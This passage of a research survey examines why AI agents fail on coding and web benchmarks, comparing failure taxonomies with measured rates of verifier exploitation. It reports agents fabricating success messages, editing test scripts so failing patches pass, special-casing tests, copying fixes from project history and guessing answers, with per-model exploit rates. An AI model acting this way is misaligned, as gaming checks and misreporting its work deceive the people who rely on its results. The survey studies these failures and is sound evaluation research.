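The published 26% combines these kinds of behaviour, so we can't count it all as exploitation. The second kind, a false closing message, is the hardest to classify. The agent may not know what the verifier reads, so the message could be a deliberate attempt to satisfy whoever is grading. It could also be a habit from training, if earlier graders rewarded reports that sounded complete. Or the model may be continuing the text in the usual way, since records of coding work tend to end with a success message. Only the first explanation requires the agent to be pursuing a score during the run.

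The 26% also leaves out any agent that wrote a made-up number into the file and passed.

### Compounding errors

Both the early decisive errors and the long tails of wasted work suggest that mistakes build on each other. In the simplest model, every step has the same probability $p$ of error, errors are independent, and any error is fatal. The probability of completing $n$ steps is then

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-p)^n$$

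| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 27 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 76% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 25% | 0.6% |

Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability $s$:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At a 1% error rate per step, the chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps, compared with about 693 steps at 0.1%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) concludes that small improvements in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can handle. But it also finds that real accuracy isn't constant over a long task, and that models may correct their own mistakes.

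Zhao and colleagues found that the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful Terminal-Bench runs. If every error had been fatal, only the other 29% of successful runs, about 177, would have passed, and the overall pass rate would have been 10% instead of 34%.

If an agent repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors, its chance of success in the model becomes $(1-p(1-r))^n$. With a 5% error rate over 27 steps, repairing four errors in five raises this from 25% to 76%. Good runs may therefore differ from bad ones more in how many errors the agent repairs than in how many it makes. Successful and failed runs had visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%). But in 92% of the successful runs the agent responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible, compared with 37% of the failed runs. Part of that difference comes from the definitions, because the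 agent has less time to respond when recovery becomes impossible early. Successful repairs took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed ones.

Errors aren't independent either, and this can greatly change the share of runs that finish without one. Suppose that 90% of runs have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other 10%, in which the agent has misunderstood something basic, have a rate of 9.1%. The average is still 1%, but because the errors cluster in runs that would fail anyway, about 81% of runs finish 100 steps without an error, compared with 37% if every run had the average rate.

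*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests the independent model directly. Its tasks are chains of API calls, in which one program requests data or actions from another, and agents attempt the same segments both singly and in sequence. GPT-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time on average. Under the independent model, that predicts a success rate of about 35% over 20 segments, but GPT-5.5 passed 72.7% of the full chains. Some of the gap comes from the grading, because a chain can pass without repeating every check that the single segments require. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes the rest to genuine competence.

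Results can also be worse than the model predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. The model therefore predicts a success rate of $0.758^4 \approx 33\%$ on tasks about four times as long, but the observed rate was 22.2%. The paper describes this as consistent with correlated errors, because an agent that forms a wrong hypothesis tends to persist in it. But if one uncorrected error is enough to fail a task, persistence doesn't explain the shortfall, because later errors don't change the outcome. In that case, Qwen3 must have been less accurate on each part of the long tasks even before making such an error. Perhaps those parts were harder, or the accumulated context reduced its accuracy.

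Across all ten models in that study, average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones. The same formula, applied to the average, predicts about 34% on long tasks, so the models as a group did better than independence predicts, while Qwen3 30B did worse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls independent compounding a useful null model but not a confirmed law. It suggests that runs tend either to go fine or to derail completely, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen.

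Compounding mistakes produce long, strange failures without any pursuit of the score. An agent that takes 17 steps building on a wrong belief can look determined, even though it is consistently carrying out one early mistake. An agent that strongly favoured whatever made passing most likely would use a step to check its directory before writing a website. Agents often skip such quick checks, which is some evidence that their search within a run is weak.

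### Failed repairs in software repositories

Agents that repair repositories fail for similar reasons. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hand-labelled 150 issues from SWE-bench Verified that at least one of three tools, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had failed to fix. The labelling took about 720 person-hours and produced 342 failure labels, because an issue could have several. Flawed reasoning accounted for roughly 65% of cases, missing knowledge for 25%, and trouble with the software environment for 10%. These shares loosely resemble the 58%, 33% and 9% that Zhao and colleagues found for their three categories, but the two studies define their categories differently.

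Some repair failures came from following the instructions too closely. In an issue from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the person reporting the bug proposed a detailed but incorrect solution. The tool implemented it, changing how the library wraps its output, but the fault was earlier, in how the library converts input. Other failures came from shallow searching. When a bug report mentioned the "verbose" option of the code checker pylint, the tool searched for that word and edited a file describing the options, but the bug was in three other files that process them.

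The tool's design affected where it failed. Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of stages instead of running in a loop, made errors in locating the fault in 51.3% of its failed issues. The two looping agents made errors in the cycle of testing and revising in about half of theirs. They repeated nearly identical edits, misread test results, or forgot their own earlier changes. For OpenHands, such errors rose from 27% of failures on easy tasks to 64% on hard ones.

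Liu and colleagues then added a second agent that reviewed the first one's plans and progress, using the list of failure types as a guide. The pair solved 24 of the 108 issues that OpenHands had failed, although both agents used the same model as before. OpenHands with a newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, solved only seven. This fits the idea that many failures came from wrong beliefs that a second agent could correct. A fairer comparison would also have rerun the original agent several times, since it would solve some of the failed issues by luck.

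Most failing agents find the right part of the project. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' edits with the human fixes. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset of the benchmark, 72% to 81% of failed runs edited all the files in the human fix, depending on the agent. On SWE-bench Verified, 59% to 67% did. Far fewer failed runs edited the same function as the human fix, but only about 30% of successful runs did either, because a bug can often be fixed in more than one place.

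In the same study, failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. This could be because harder tasks take longer and fail more often, so the difference isn't clear evidence that more steps bring more errors.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, separated the two explanations using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones. But when they compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that only some agents solved, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

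The second comparison is also confounded, since stronger agents may do more reading and testing. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68), but they often ran on newer models, so the correlation doesn't show that waiting would help a given agent. With only one run per agent and task, we can't tell whether an agent does better on a problem when it takes longer. The data do show that a long run isn't a reliable sign of confusion.

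The study also examined 12 tasks that looked easy, because the human fix changed at most ten lines in a single file, but that no agent solved. The best agent found the right file every time and edited it in ten of the 12 tasks. In one of them, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time someone saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The human fix was three lines that restore the original resolution before saving. The best agent instead changed four files that control the display, to prevent the doubling. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the 12 failures to this kind of poor architectural judgment, in which an agent treats a symptom or misjudges how far the fix should reach.

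### Failures that belong to the tests

Agents may also all fail an apparently easy task because its test is wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (82 tasks) had tests that reject working solutions. Those 82 tasks alone make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and some of the unaudited tasks may have the same fault.

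Some of the failures in the studies above may be due to faulty tasks. The best agent in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data solved 79.2% of the benchmark and failed 104 tasks. If those included all 82 faulty tasks, only 22 of the failures would clearly be the agent's own. The true overlap is unknown and probably smaller, because an agent can pass a faulty test, for example by remembering the answer. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce original human fixes. But the 12 easy-looking tasks are especially suspect, because Mehtiyev and Assunção judged the agents' patches largely by comparing them with the human fix. A patch that solves the problem at a different level could be valid and still fail a narrow test.

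OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, which estimated that 30% of tasks were broken, raises the same problem for stronger agents. OpenAI notes that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which leaves about 144 tasks unsolved. If the 30% estimate holds for these same tasks, about 219 are broken, so at least 75 broken tasks must have been passed. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little. Passing a test that requires details the task doesn't state is more suspicious, and The Decoder reported that some models had copied solutions from the project's history.

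As agents improve, faulty tasks can make up a larger share of the remaining failures. A few dozen bad tests cause only a small share of the failures of a weak agent that fails 77% of tasks, but they could cause most of a strong agent's failures. Annotators who assume that the agent was at fault would then be explaining errors it never made. Zhao and colleagues' list includes blockers in the environment but not faulty verifiers, so the nearest labels for a failure caused by an unstated requirement would be a false premise or a knowledge gap.

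The software that runs the agents can also cause failures. Wang and colleagues searched the raw records of Who&When, the collection of failed runs that Barke and colleagues partly relabelled. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the lead agent, and the software around it then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Someone who reads only the end of the record could mistake this for fabricated success. In 21 of 25 such runs, Who&When's human annotators blamed an agent other than the lead one.

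### Why exploitation hardly appears

None of these studies reports a rate of exploitation. Mostly this is because none of them set out to count it.

| Study | How it sorts failures | Closest label to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Trigger of the decisive error, then behaviour after lock-in | Fabricated success |
| Liu and colleagues | 25 failure types in locating, repairing and testing | "Validation retreat", editing a test so that it passes |
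| *Pairing Matters* | Five types, including loops, wrong fixes and broken exchanges with the scaffold | None |
| Majgaonkar and colleagues | Length of the run and location of the edits | None |
| Mehtiyev and Assunção | Sequence of reading, editing and testing steps | None |

Of these failures, validation retreat is the closest to exploitation. In one run on the web framework Django, the agent's patch failed its tests, and the agent changed the test script instead of the patch. Its stated reason was that the new version would "better match real Django usage". The official SWE-bench tests are separate, so editing this script couldn't raise the agent's score, but the behavior is the same as gaming a verifier, applied to a check the agent could reach. Liu and colleagues class validation retreat, along with repetitive edits and abrupt changes of strategy, as a breakdown in testing.

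Another label covers patches that fit only the case described in the issue, like the invented agent's patch that special-cased one leap day. In the example given for this label, the agent had to cancel password-reset links when a user's email address changed, and it assumed that every project stores the address in a field called "email". Its patch works for the reported case but breaks for projects that use another name. This looks like an honest but narrow fix, more innocent than the leap-day patch, though the same label would also cover deliberate special-casing.

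The labelling rule can also hide exploitation, as in SWE-Marathon's C compiler run. If a terminal agent doesn't know how to use a tool and instead writes the expected output directly into a file, Zhao and colleagues' method would probably record the cause as a knowledge gap. The attempt to cheat could appear only under "fabricated success".

SWE-Marathon's reviewers did have a label for reward hacking and used it for 15.4% of the failures they classified. Its tasks are far longer and its models newer, so the label alone can't account for the difference. But as with MAST, the lack of such a label isn't evidence that exploitation was absent. The hand-labelled studies support a narrower claim, that people could usually find an ordinary mistake in these failed runs that was enough to explain the outcome.

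The choice of models also limits how well the results apply to current agents. Zhao and colleagues' seven models all date from 2025, Liu and colleagues used one from 2024, and Mehtiyev and Assunção's agents range from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. If newer models make fewer ordinary mistakes, exploitation could make up a larger share of failures even if agents attempt it no more often. For example, if an older agent fails 600 of 1,000 runs through ordinary mistakes and is caught cheating in another 20, exploitation accounts for 3.2% of its failures. If a newer agent fails only 100 runs through ordinary mistakes and is still caught cheating in 20, the share is 16.7%.

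## Reviewed failures of web and computer-use agents

Agents that work through a browser or desktop also fail mostly through ordinary mistakes, though different ones. They scroll up and down the same page, click buttons that do nothing, and fill in forms without saving them. In about one in ten of the failures recorded on benchmarks for these agents, reviewers found that the checker had rejected work that met the request.

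### Failures that the checker got wrong

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two models, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, independently read every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus 30 on which they agreed. The human labels decided those 104 cases, with a majority vote where the two groups differed.

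The reviewers first asked whether the agent had really failed. Three of the benchmarks are new here. VisualWebArena adds web tasks that depend on images, WorkArena uses the workplace software ServiceNow, and AssistantBench contains questions about the live web.

| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Genuine failures | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
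| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%). In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the checker marked the run as a failure. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, from another.

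Reviewers had trouble agreeing on these verdicts. On the 104 runs that all four annotators judged, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% for one annotator to 20.2% for another. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 cases where correct work was rejected instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

A larger audit of a single benchmark found a similar rate. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in four settings. Human reviewers checked all 468 recorded failures and found that 47 (10.0%) were actually successes. The WebArena rate in the table above is twice as high, but it is based on 23 runs and has a 95% interval of about 10% to 42%.

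Errors of this size can change the result of a comparison. In one comparison, Gan and colleagues tested the same agent with limits of 15 and 25 actions. The automatic scores were 49 and 43 tasks, which suggested that allowing more actions made the agent worse. After the corrections, the scores were 58 and 57.

Sometimes both the agent and the checker are at fault. One task asked for the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. The agent had the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes, by its fourth step, but then sent several final actions in an invalid format. When it eventually exited correctly, the system still recorded an execution error.

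Both audits covered only recorded failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores. In its best setting, GPT-5.5 went from 51 passes to 63, but nobody checked whether the original 51 were correct.

A checker designed to accept more correct work may also accept more bad work. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) is a benchmark of 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, including a music service, a sales database and an email client. Each task has several criteria. When a criterion has no single unambiguous result, up to three graders are applied in turn, and one acceptance is enough: a check of the site's data, a pattern match on the agent's actions, and a language model. This lets through correct solutions that the first grader rejects, but it also gives a wrong solution up to three chances to pass. If each of the three graders independently accepted 5% of bad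 results, about 14% would pass.

### What GPT-5.5 got wrong on WebArena-Lite

Gan and colleagues then labelled the 102 genuine failures from GPT-5.5's best setting. In this setting, the agent updated a structured memory after each action and had written guidance on the usual route through the site for most tasks. It could take up to 25 actions. Reviewers labelled each run by its *first consequential error*, the earliest action, omission or unsupported belief that materially reduced the chance of finishing in the actions left. They had 16 failure modes to choose from, which fall into a few broader groups:

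| Group | Failure modes | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Scrolling up and down (32), repeating an action (7), repeating a search (3), moving in circles between pages (2) | 44 | 43.1% |
| Answering without enough evidence | Premature answer (13), unsupported guess (3) | 16 | 15.7% |
| Actions that don't work | Invalid format (9), click with no effect (4), other execution error (1) | 14 | 13.7% |
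| Unfinished exploration | Out of actions before reaching the right page | 13 | 12.7% |
| Incomplete form or edit | Missing input, save, submission or confirmation | 8 | 7.8% |
| Wrong value or item | Similar but incorrect person, date, count or place | 6 | 5.9% |
| Other modes | Missing part of an answer, wrong page, failure to stop after finishing, valid answer rejected for its format | 1 | 1.0% |

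Some of these labels describe symptoms, so the table shows more about what failing agents do than why they do it. An agent may scroll up and down because it wrongly believes that the information is on the page, which Zhao and colleagues would have called a false premise in their Terminal-Bench study. "Unfinished exploration" means only that the agent ran out of actions before it got where it needed to go.

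Some of the wandering probably came from not knowing the route. On the 20 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved only with the written guidance, the average number of actions fell from 15.0 to 8.9, and the number of runs that hit the limit fell from seven to one. But the comparison is partly circular, because it covers only tasks on which the unguided run failed, and failed runs tend to be longer anyway.

Guidance could also mislead the agent. With guidance, the agent failed 14 tasks that it had solved without help. One of them asked for the café nearest to Hunt Library, and an incomplete hint led the agent to a café that the evidence didn't support. Each task was run only once per setting, so some of these changes must be due to chance, and the net gain of six tasks wasn't statistically significant.

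Gan and colleagues measured how far the failed runs got by splitting each task into subgoals that a reviewer could check. Progress after a given step is the share of subgoals satisfied at that point. It can fall if the agent overwrites a correct entry or leaves a correct state. Among 40 failures that used up all their actions and had enough evidence to analyse, peak progress averaged 56.2%. Eight of these runs reached at least 80%, and none reached 100%.

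The agent was more optimistic in its notes. In 18 of the 102 failed runs, it recorded at least 80% progress in memory, including seven in which it recorded 100%. By its account, its first action added an average of 23.6 percentage points of progress, its second 19.0, and its sixth 4.2. Like the terminal agents that kept working after lock-in, many of these agents did most of their useful work early.

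### Planning, execution and feedback

Dong and colleagues sorted their 122 genuine failures by the point in the agent's loop where the first decisive error occurred. They adapted MAST to a single agent by dropping the failure modes that require several agents and adding one for selecting the wrong thing on the screen.

| Tier | Causes | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Breaking the specification (18), planning in circles (20), relying on a feature that doesn't exist (5) | 43 | 35.2% |
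| Execution | Wrong control or coordinates (9), bad tool arguments (6), lost state (2) | 17 | 13.9% |
| Verification and feedback | Repeating an action that has no effect (36), stopping early (8), missing or wrong check (4) | 48 | 39.3% |
| Outside the tiers | | 6 | 4.9% |
| Ambiguous | | 8 | 6.6% |

In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". This counts as a feedback failure because the agent didn't detect that its action had no effect. Under the rule, repetition counts as a planning failure if the agent repeats itself because it can't generate another approach.

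The two cases can look identical in the record. This may be one reason the two model judges agreed only moderately on causes (kappa 0.41), although they agreed much better on whether the agent had failed (0.71). Reclassifying only three of the 36 no-effect runs as planning would reverse the order of the two largest tiers.

The total amount of repetition depends less on that choice. Planning in circles and no-effect repetition together account for 56 of the 122 failures (45.9%), close to the 43.1% on WebArena-Lite.

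This repetition suggests weak search within a run, as does terminal agents' failure to make quick checks. After a few clicks have left a page unchanged, nearly any other action would be more likely to help.

### Lost state

A terminal agent usually leaves its work in files that it can reopen, but a web agent sees only one page at a time. It keeps what it read on earlier pages only in its context or notes, and it may lose what it typed into a form unless it saves. An agent loses state when it no longer has, or no longer uses, something it established earlier.

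One WebArena-Pro run by Qwen 3.6 27B shows where this can happen:

1. The agent had to email bob@techcorp.local that Spotify Premium costs C$11.99 a month. The task involved a personal finance application and a separate email client.
2. To get this right, the agent had to carry both the address and the price into the message.
3. It wrote to bob@example.com and gave the price as $9.99.
4. It clicked Send and reported that it had finished.

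Kerboua and colleagues list this as choosing the wrong values. The agent may have read the right values and lost them when it changed applications. It may also have misread the page, or filled in a familiar price from its training, since Spotify Premium cost $9.99 in the United States for years. The final email looks the same in each case, so it is hard to count how often agents lose state.

In one WebArena-Lite task, GPT-5.5 had to post a question about a games console in a particular forum. It succeeded in a run without written guidance. In another run, with guidance that described only the general way to submit a post, it lost track of which forum to use.

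Lost state accounts for two of Dong and colleagues' 122 failures, and Gan and colleagues have no label for it. But results on WebArena-Pro suggest that agents have trouble carrying information between applications. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 65.7% of tasks that used one application and 55.2% of those that used several. The open-weight model Gemma4 31B fell from 38.2% to 13.5%. Tasks with several applications also tend to need more steps, so we can't attribute the whole drop to lost state.

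An agent can also lose track of changes it has made to the site. In *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a person wears a camera while an agent shops, saves videos or bookmarks places for them on simulated websites. The request or the scene may change partway through. In one shopping task, the user asks for the tortillas they are using and later asks for a spread. The agent passes only if the cart contains the right quantities of both and nothing else.

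Chen and colleagues tested how the timing of a changed request affected success on 98 tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded on 73.5% of the tasks when the change arrived while it was still working, but on only 53.1% when the change arrived after it had finished. In most of the tasks that it solved only with the earlier change, it responded to the later change by finding a valid new item but leaving the old one selected.

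With live video, 9.2% of the benchmark's failures were failures to correct the site or check its final state. But agents seldom had to undo finished work. Only 14.6% of changes to the request arrived when the site already met the original request and needed correcting to meet the new one.

### Premature termination

Agents on these benchmarks usually decide for themselves when to stop. Stopping or declaring success before the task is complete is *premature termination*. Another WebArena-Pro run by Qwen 3.6 27B shows a simple case, on a music service:

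1. The agent created a collection called VOCALS_CONFIRMED.
2. It added a track called "STAYIN' AT HOME - VOCALS".
3. It declared the task done after seven actions, with "FLYING AWAY (VOCALS)", a track the task required, still missing.

On WebArena-Lite, GPT-5.5 had to produce a sales report for February. It entered the right dates but stopped without running the report, although it had 43 actions left and its memory recorded substantial progress. On WebArena-Pro, two Gemma models found the closing date and status of a sales deal, then declared the task done without sending the answer to the user.

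None of these agents gained anything by stopping. Training that rewards shorter runs could make an agent skip a final check, but that would be a trained habit, and in these cases skipping the check made the agent fail.

The largest published share comes from Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*. They used reinforcement learning to train small open-weight models on office and scientific software, with new tasks that matched each model's current ability. People then reviewed the failures of the best agent, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on five applications in turn, and gave each failure one root cause:

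| Root cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or poor planning | 37% |
| Premature termination | 30.4% |
| Selecting the wrong thing on the screen | 11.9% |
| Repeating an action with no effect | 11.5% |
| Misunderstanding the task | 7.0% |
| Other | 2.2% |

These percentages are consistent with a sample of 270 failures, about as many as that agent would produce in one pass through the paper's 376 test tasks at its success rates. If the sample was that size, 82 of the failures were premature terminations and 19 were misunderstood tasks.

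The definition of premature termination covers any agent that declares success without verifying that the result meets the request, even if it went through every step but got one wrong. Dong and colleagues would count some of these cases as missing or wrong checks.

Training could have contributed to the 30.4%. It rewarded the runs that a model called CUAJudge accepted as successful. In a sample of 288 runs, people agreed with 94.5% of those acceptances, so about one accepted run in 18 had not succeeded. If some of those failed runs had stopped early, training would have rewarded early stopping. Xue and colleagues don't compare the causes of failure before and after training, so this is unconfirmed.

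A false premise can also make an agent stop. On WebArena-Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 had to publish a page called "my summer vacation", but it concluded that the page didn't exist and gave up. The other four coding agents found the page and published it. Reviewers would classify this failure as a mistaken search if they went by the earliest error, or as premature termination if they went by how the run ended.

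Other agents run out of steps before they finish. In one run, Kimi 3.1 Pro collected order details from two applications and filled in a sales order in a third, but reached the 50-step limit with the order still marked "Not Saved".

Failures of this kind were common among the eight models that Kerboua and colleagues ran in a simple ReAct-style loop. They report that 878 of 1,683 failures (52.2%) reached the limit, but the paper's success rates imply about 1,900 failures, which would make the share about 46%. Among five newer coding agents, including Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Opus 5.5, 92 of 633 failures (14.5%) reached the limit.

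The other 541 runs ended earlier, though not all prematurely. Some agents had finished with a wrong answer, and others stopped to ask a question or refused the task. The models and scaffolds both differed between the two groups, so it isn't clear which caused the difference.

### Why the shares can't be averaged

The studies differ in what they sampled and how they labelled it. In the table below, "repetition" combines each study's labels for agents that go in circles or repeat themselves.

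| Study | Agents | Failed runs | Labelling rule | Repetition | Premature termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan and colleagues | GPT-5.5 with memory and guidance, up to 25 actions | 102 | People label the first consequential error | 43.1% | 12.7% |
| Dong and colleagues | Public runs by several agents on five benchmarks | 122 | Two models and two groups of people label the earliest decisive failure | 45.9% | 6.6% |
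| Xue and colleagues | A small model trained on five applications, up to 25 steps | About 270 | People assign one root cause | 11.5% | 30.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Terra, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-27B, up to 20 steps | 604 | A model assigns a category, and a person decides the unclear cases | No separate figure | No separate figure |
| Kerboua and colleagues | Eight models in a simple loop and five coding agents, up to 50 steps | 1,683 and 633 | Examples of failures, without shares by cause | Not counted | Not counted |

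The simple average of the three figures for premature termination is 16.6%, and pooling the runs gives about 21%, but neither is the rate for any one of these agents. The pooled figure is higher mostly because the study with the broadest definition also has the most failures.

Using a common definition would narrow the gap. Adding missing or wrong checks to early stops would raise Dong and colleagues' figure from 6.6% to 9.8%. On WebArena-Lite, adding unsupported guesses and incomplete forms to premature answers would give 23.5%, much closer to the 30.4% for the small trained model. Reviewers would have to reread the runs to apply a common definition properly, since an unsaved form may mean that the agent ran out of time.

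The tasks matter at least as much. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the full request in text, 90.2% of failures occurred because the agent didn't match the request to a suitable item on the website. With live video, the two strongest of the four models failed most often because they misjudged what the user wanted, which accounted for 45.7% of their failures. They settled on an ambiguous target or kept pursuing a target after the request had changed.

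The selection of failures also affects the results. The four models' success rates imply about 800 failures across the benchmark's three settings, but only 604 were eligible for the analysis.

### Exploit-like behaviour under other names

No category in these studies covers gaming the verifier. The closest in the WebArena-Lite audit is the *unsupported guess*, an answer with no basis in anything the agent saw. It accounts for three of the 102 failures.

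A guess can be a mild form of exploitation. If a wrong answer scores no lower than no answer, an agent that can't find the information can raise its expected score from 0 to $g$ by guessing, where $g$ is the probability that the guess is correct. The agent might also guess because it has learned to always give an answer, or because it mistakes the guess for knowledge.

Correct guesses don't appear among the failures. If one guess in four succeeds, three failed guesses would come with about one unearned pass.

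WebArena-Pro provides some evidence of such passes. Kerboua and colleagues selected 43 tasks that appeared to need the content of an audio or video file, then removed the tools for transcribing audio and viewing video. Opus 5.5 still passed six of them (14.0%). Gemini 3.1 Pro passed one, which the researchers attribute to a correct guess.

They don't explain the six passes by Opus. Some questions may have been easy to guess, such as the benchmark's question about whether an electronics video shows any soldering. Some tasks may not have needed the media. The agent also had a command line, which might have given it another way to reach the files. These explanations range from luck to a deliberate workaround, and distinguishing them would require reading the trajectories.

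False reports of success are less informative. Seven failed runs on WebArena-Lite recorded 100% progress in memory, which the checker doesn't read. The run with the mistaken email about Spotify also ended with a report of completion, but the checks on the recipient and the price would fail whatever the agent claimed. At least one agent disclosed that its job was incomplete. After failing to create all six requested files, Codex named one that was still missing.

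One study did look for exploitation during training. If an agent learns to fool the judge that rewards it, the judge should increasingly accept runs that people reject. Xue and colleagues compared CUAJudge with human reviewers on 96 runs from each of three rounds of training. People agreed with 98.0% of its acceptances in the first round, 89.1% in the second and 95.8% in the third. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent hadn't found an exploitable shortcut. The test would probably catch a widespread exploit, but with so few runs it could easily miss a rare one, and it can't detect a trick that also fools the human reviewers.

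The environments left agents fewer obvious ways to cheat than a code repository does. A web agent usually can't edit the tests, because they run outside the browser. WebArena-Pro also disabled web search, blocked custom JavaScript in the coding agents' browser and restricted browsing to the sites needed for the task. In EgoUseBench, agents couldn't see the evaluation labels, and the designers checked whether anyone could solve a task without the video. Experiments that instruct agents to attack test more directly whether they could still get around such barriers.

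Exploitation is probably uncommon among the failed runs, since reviewers could usually describe what went wrong as an ordinary mistake. But these studies don't give a reliable upper limit on its rate. If reviewers had searched all 102 WebArena-Lite failures for exploits and found none, the 95% upper limit would be about 3%. That calculation doesn't apply because they weren't searching for exploits and had no label for them. Neither audit reviewed the passing runs, where a successful exploit would appear.

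## Benchmarks that count mistakes and exploits in the same runs

Three benchmarks from 2026 checked every run for exploitation, whether it passed or failed. On *SWE-Marathon*, 13.8% of runs contained an exploit attempt. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) found attempts in only 1.3%. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), four models judged the same runs, and the share flagged as suspicious ranged from 15% to 68% depending on the judge.

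### Failures and exploits on very long tasks

*SWE-Marathon* tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold, with five attempts at each of 20 tasks. Agents had two to ten hours for tasks such as building a C compiler, cloning a chat service or rewriting the Kubernetes server software in another language. Nearly all the tasks are graded all-or-nothing, so a compiler that handles 99% of the test programs scores zero. No combination passed more than 30% of its runs.

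The 13.8% corresponds to 179 runs. In 132 of them (10.2% of all runs), the agent's submitted work still contained the bypass, but none of the 132 earned any reward. To prepare for such bypasses, the developers had agents attack the tasks before release and fixed the 12 exploits they found. The audit can detect only exploits that leave a trace, so both percentages are lower bounds.

With GPT-5.5 as the reader, the benchmark's priority cascade sorted 526 failures as follows:

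| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation failure: the submitted work is wrong or doesn't run | 219 | 41.6% |
| Timeout | 165 | 31.4% |
| Exploitation | 81 | 15.4% |
| Premature termination | 40 | 7.6% |
| Poor self-verification | 21 | 4.0% |

This is the most direct published estimate of the share of failures that are exploits, but it covers only ten of the 20 tasks. We can roughly bound the share for the whole benchmark. No combination passed more than 30%, so at least 910 of the 1,300 runs failed. The 132 submitted bypasses therefore make up between 10.2% and 14.5% of all failures.

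Poor self-verification is rarely the main label, but GPT-5.5 flagged some weakness in testing in 524 of the 526 failures. In one failure, an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 passed 34,212 of its own checks and failed none. The official tests also included invalid programs that the agent's checks had wrongly accepted.

Opus 4.7 also attempted the C compiler task whose tests GPT-5.5 tried to game. It submitted its work with 778 of the 780 visible tests passing and scored zero, which counts as premature termination. An agent that cared only about the score had no reason to submit with two known failures, since a near miss earned no credit. It could have kept working, or special-cased the last two tests as GPT-5.5 did.

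### Differences between models, scaffolds and tasks

The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | With an exploit attempt | With a bypass in the submitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 28.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 27.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9.0% | 1.0% |
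| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 100 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The models also differ in how often they submit a bypass once they have started on one. GPT-5.5 did so in 52 of the 57 runs where it took a first step, compared with two of 19 for the two Claude models.

The scaffold seems to matter too. With GPT-5.5, exploitation accounts for 57% of the classified failures in the Terminus 2 scaffold (24 of 42) but 24% in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. With Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, none of the classified failures are exploits. Excluding GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2 would lower the overall share of exploits from 15.4% to 11.8%.

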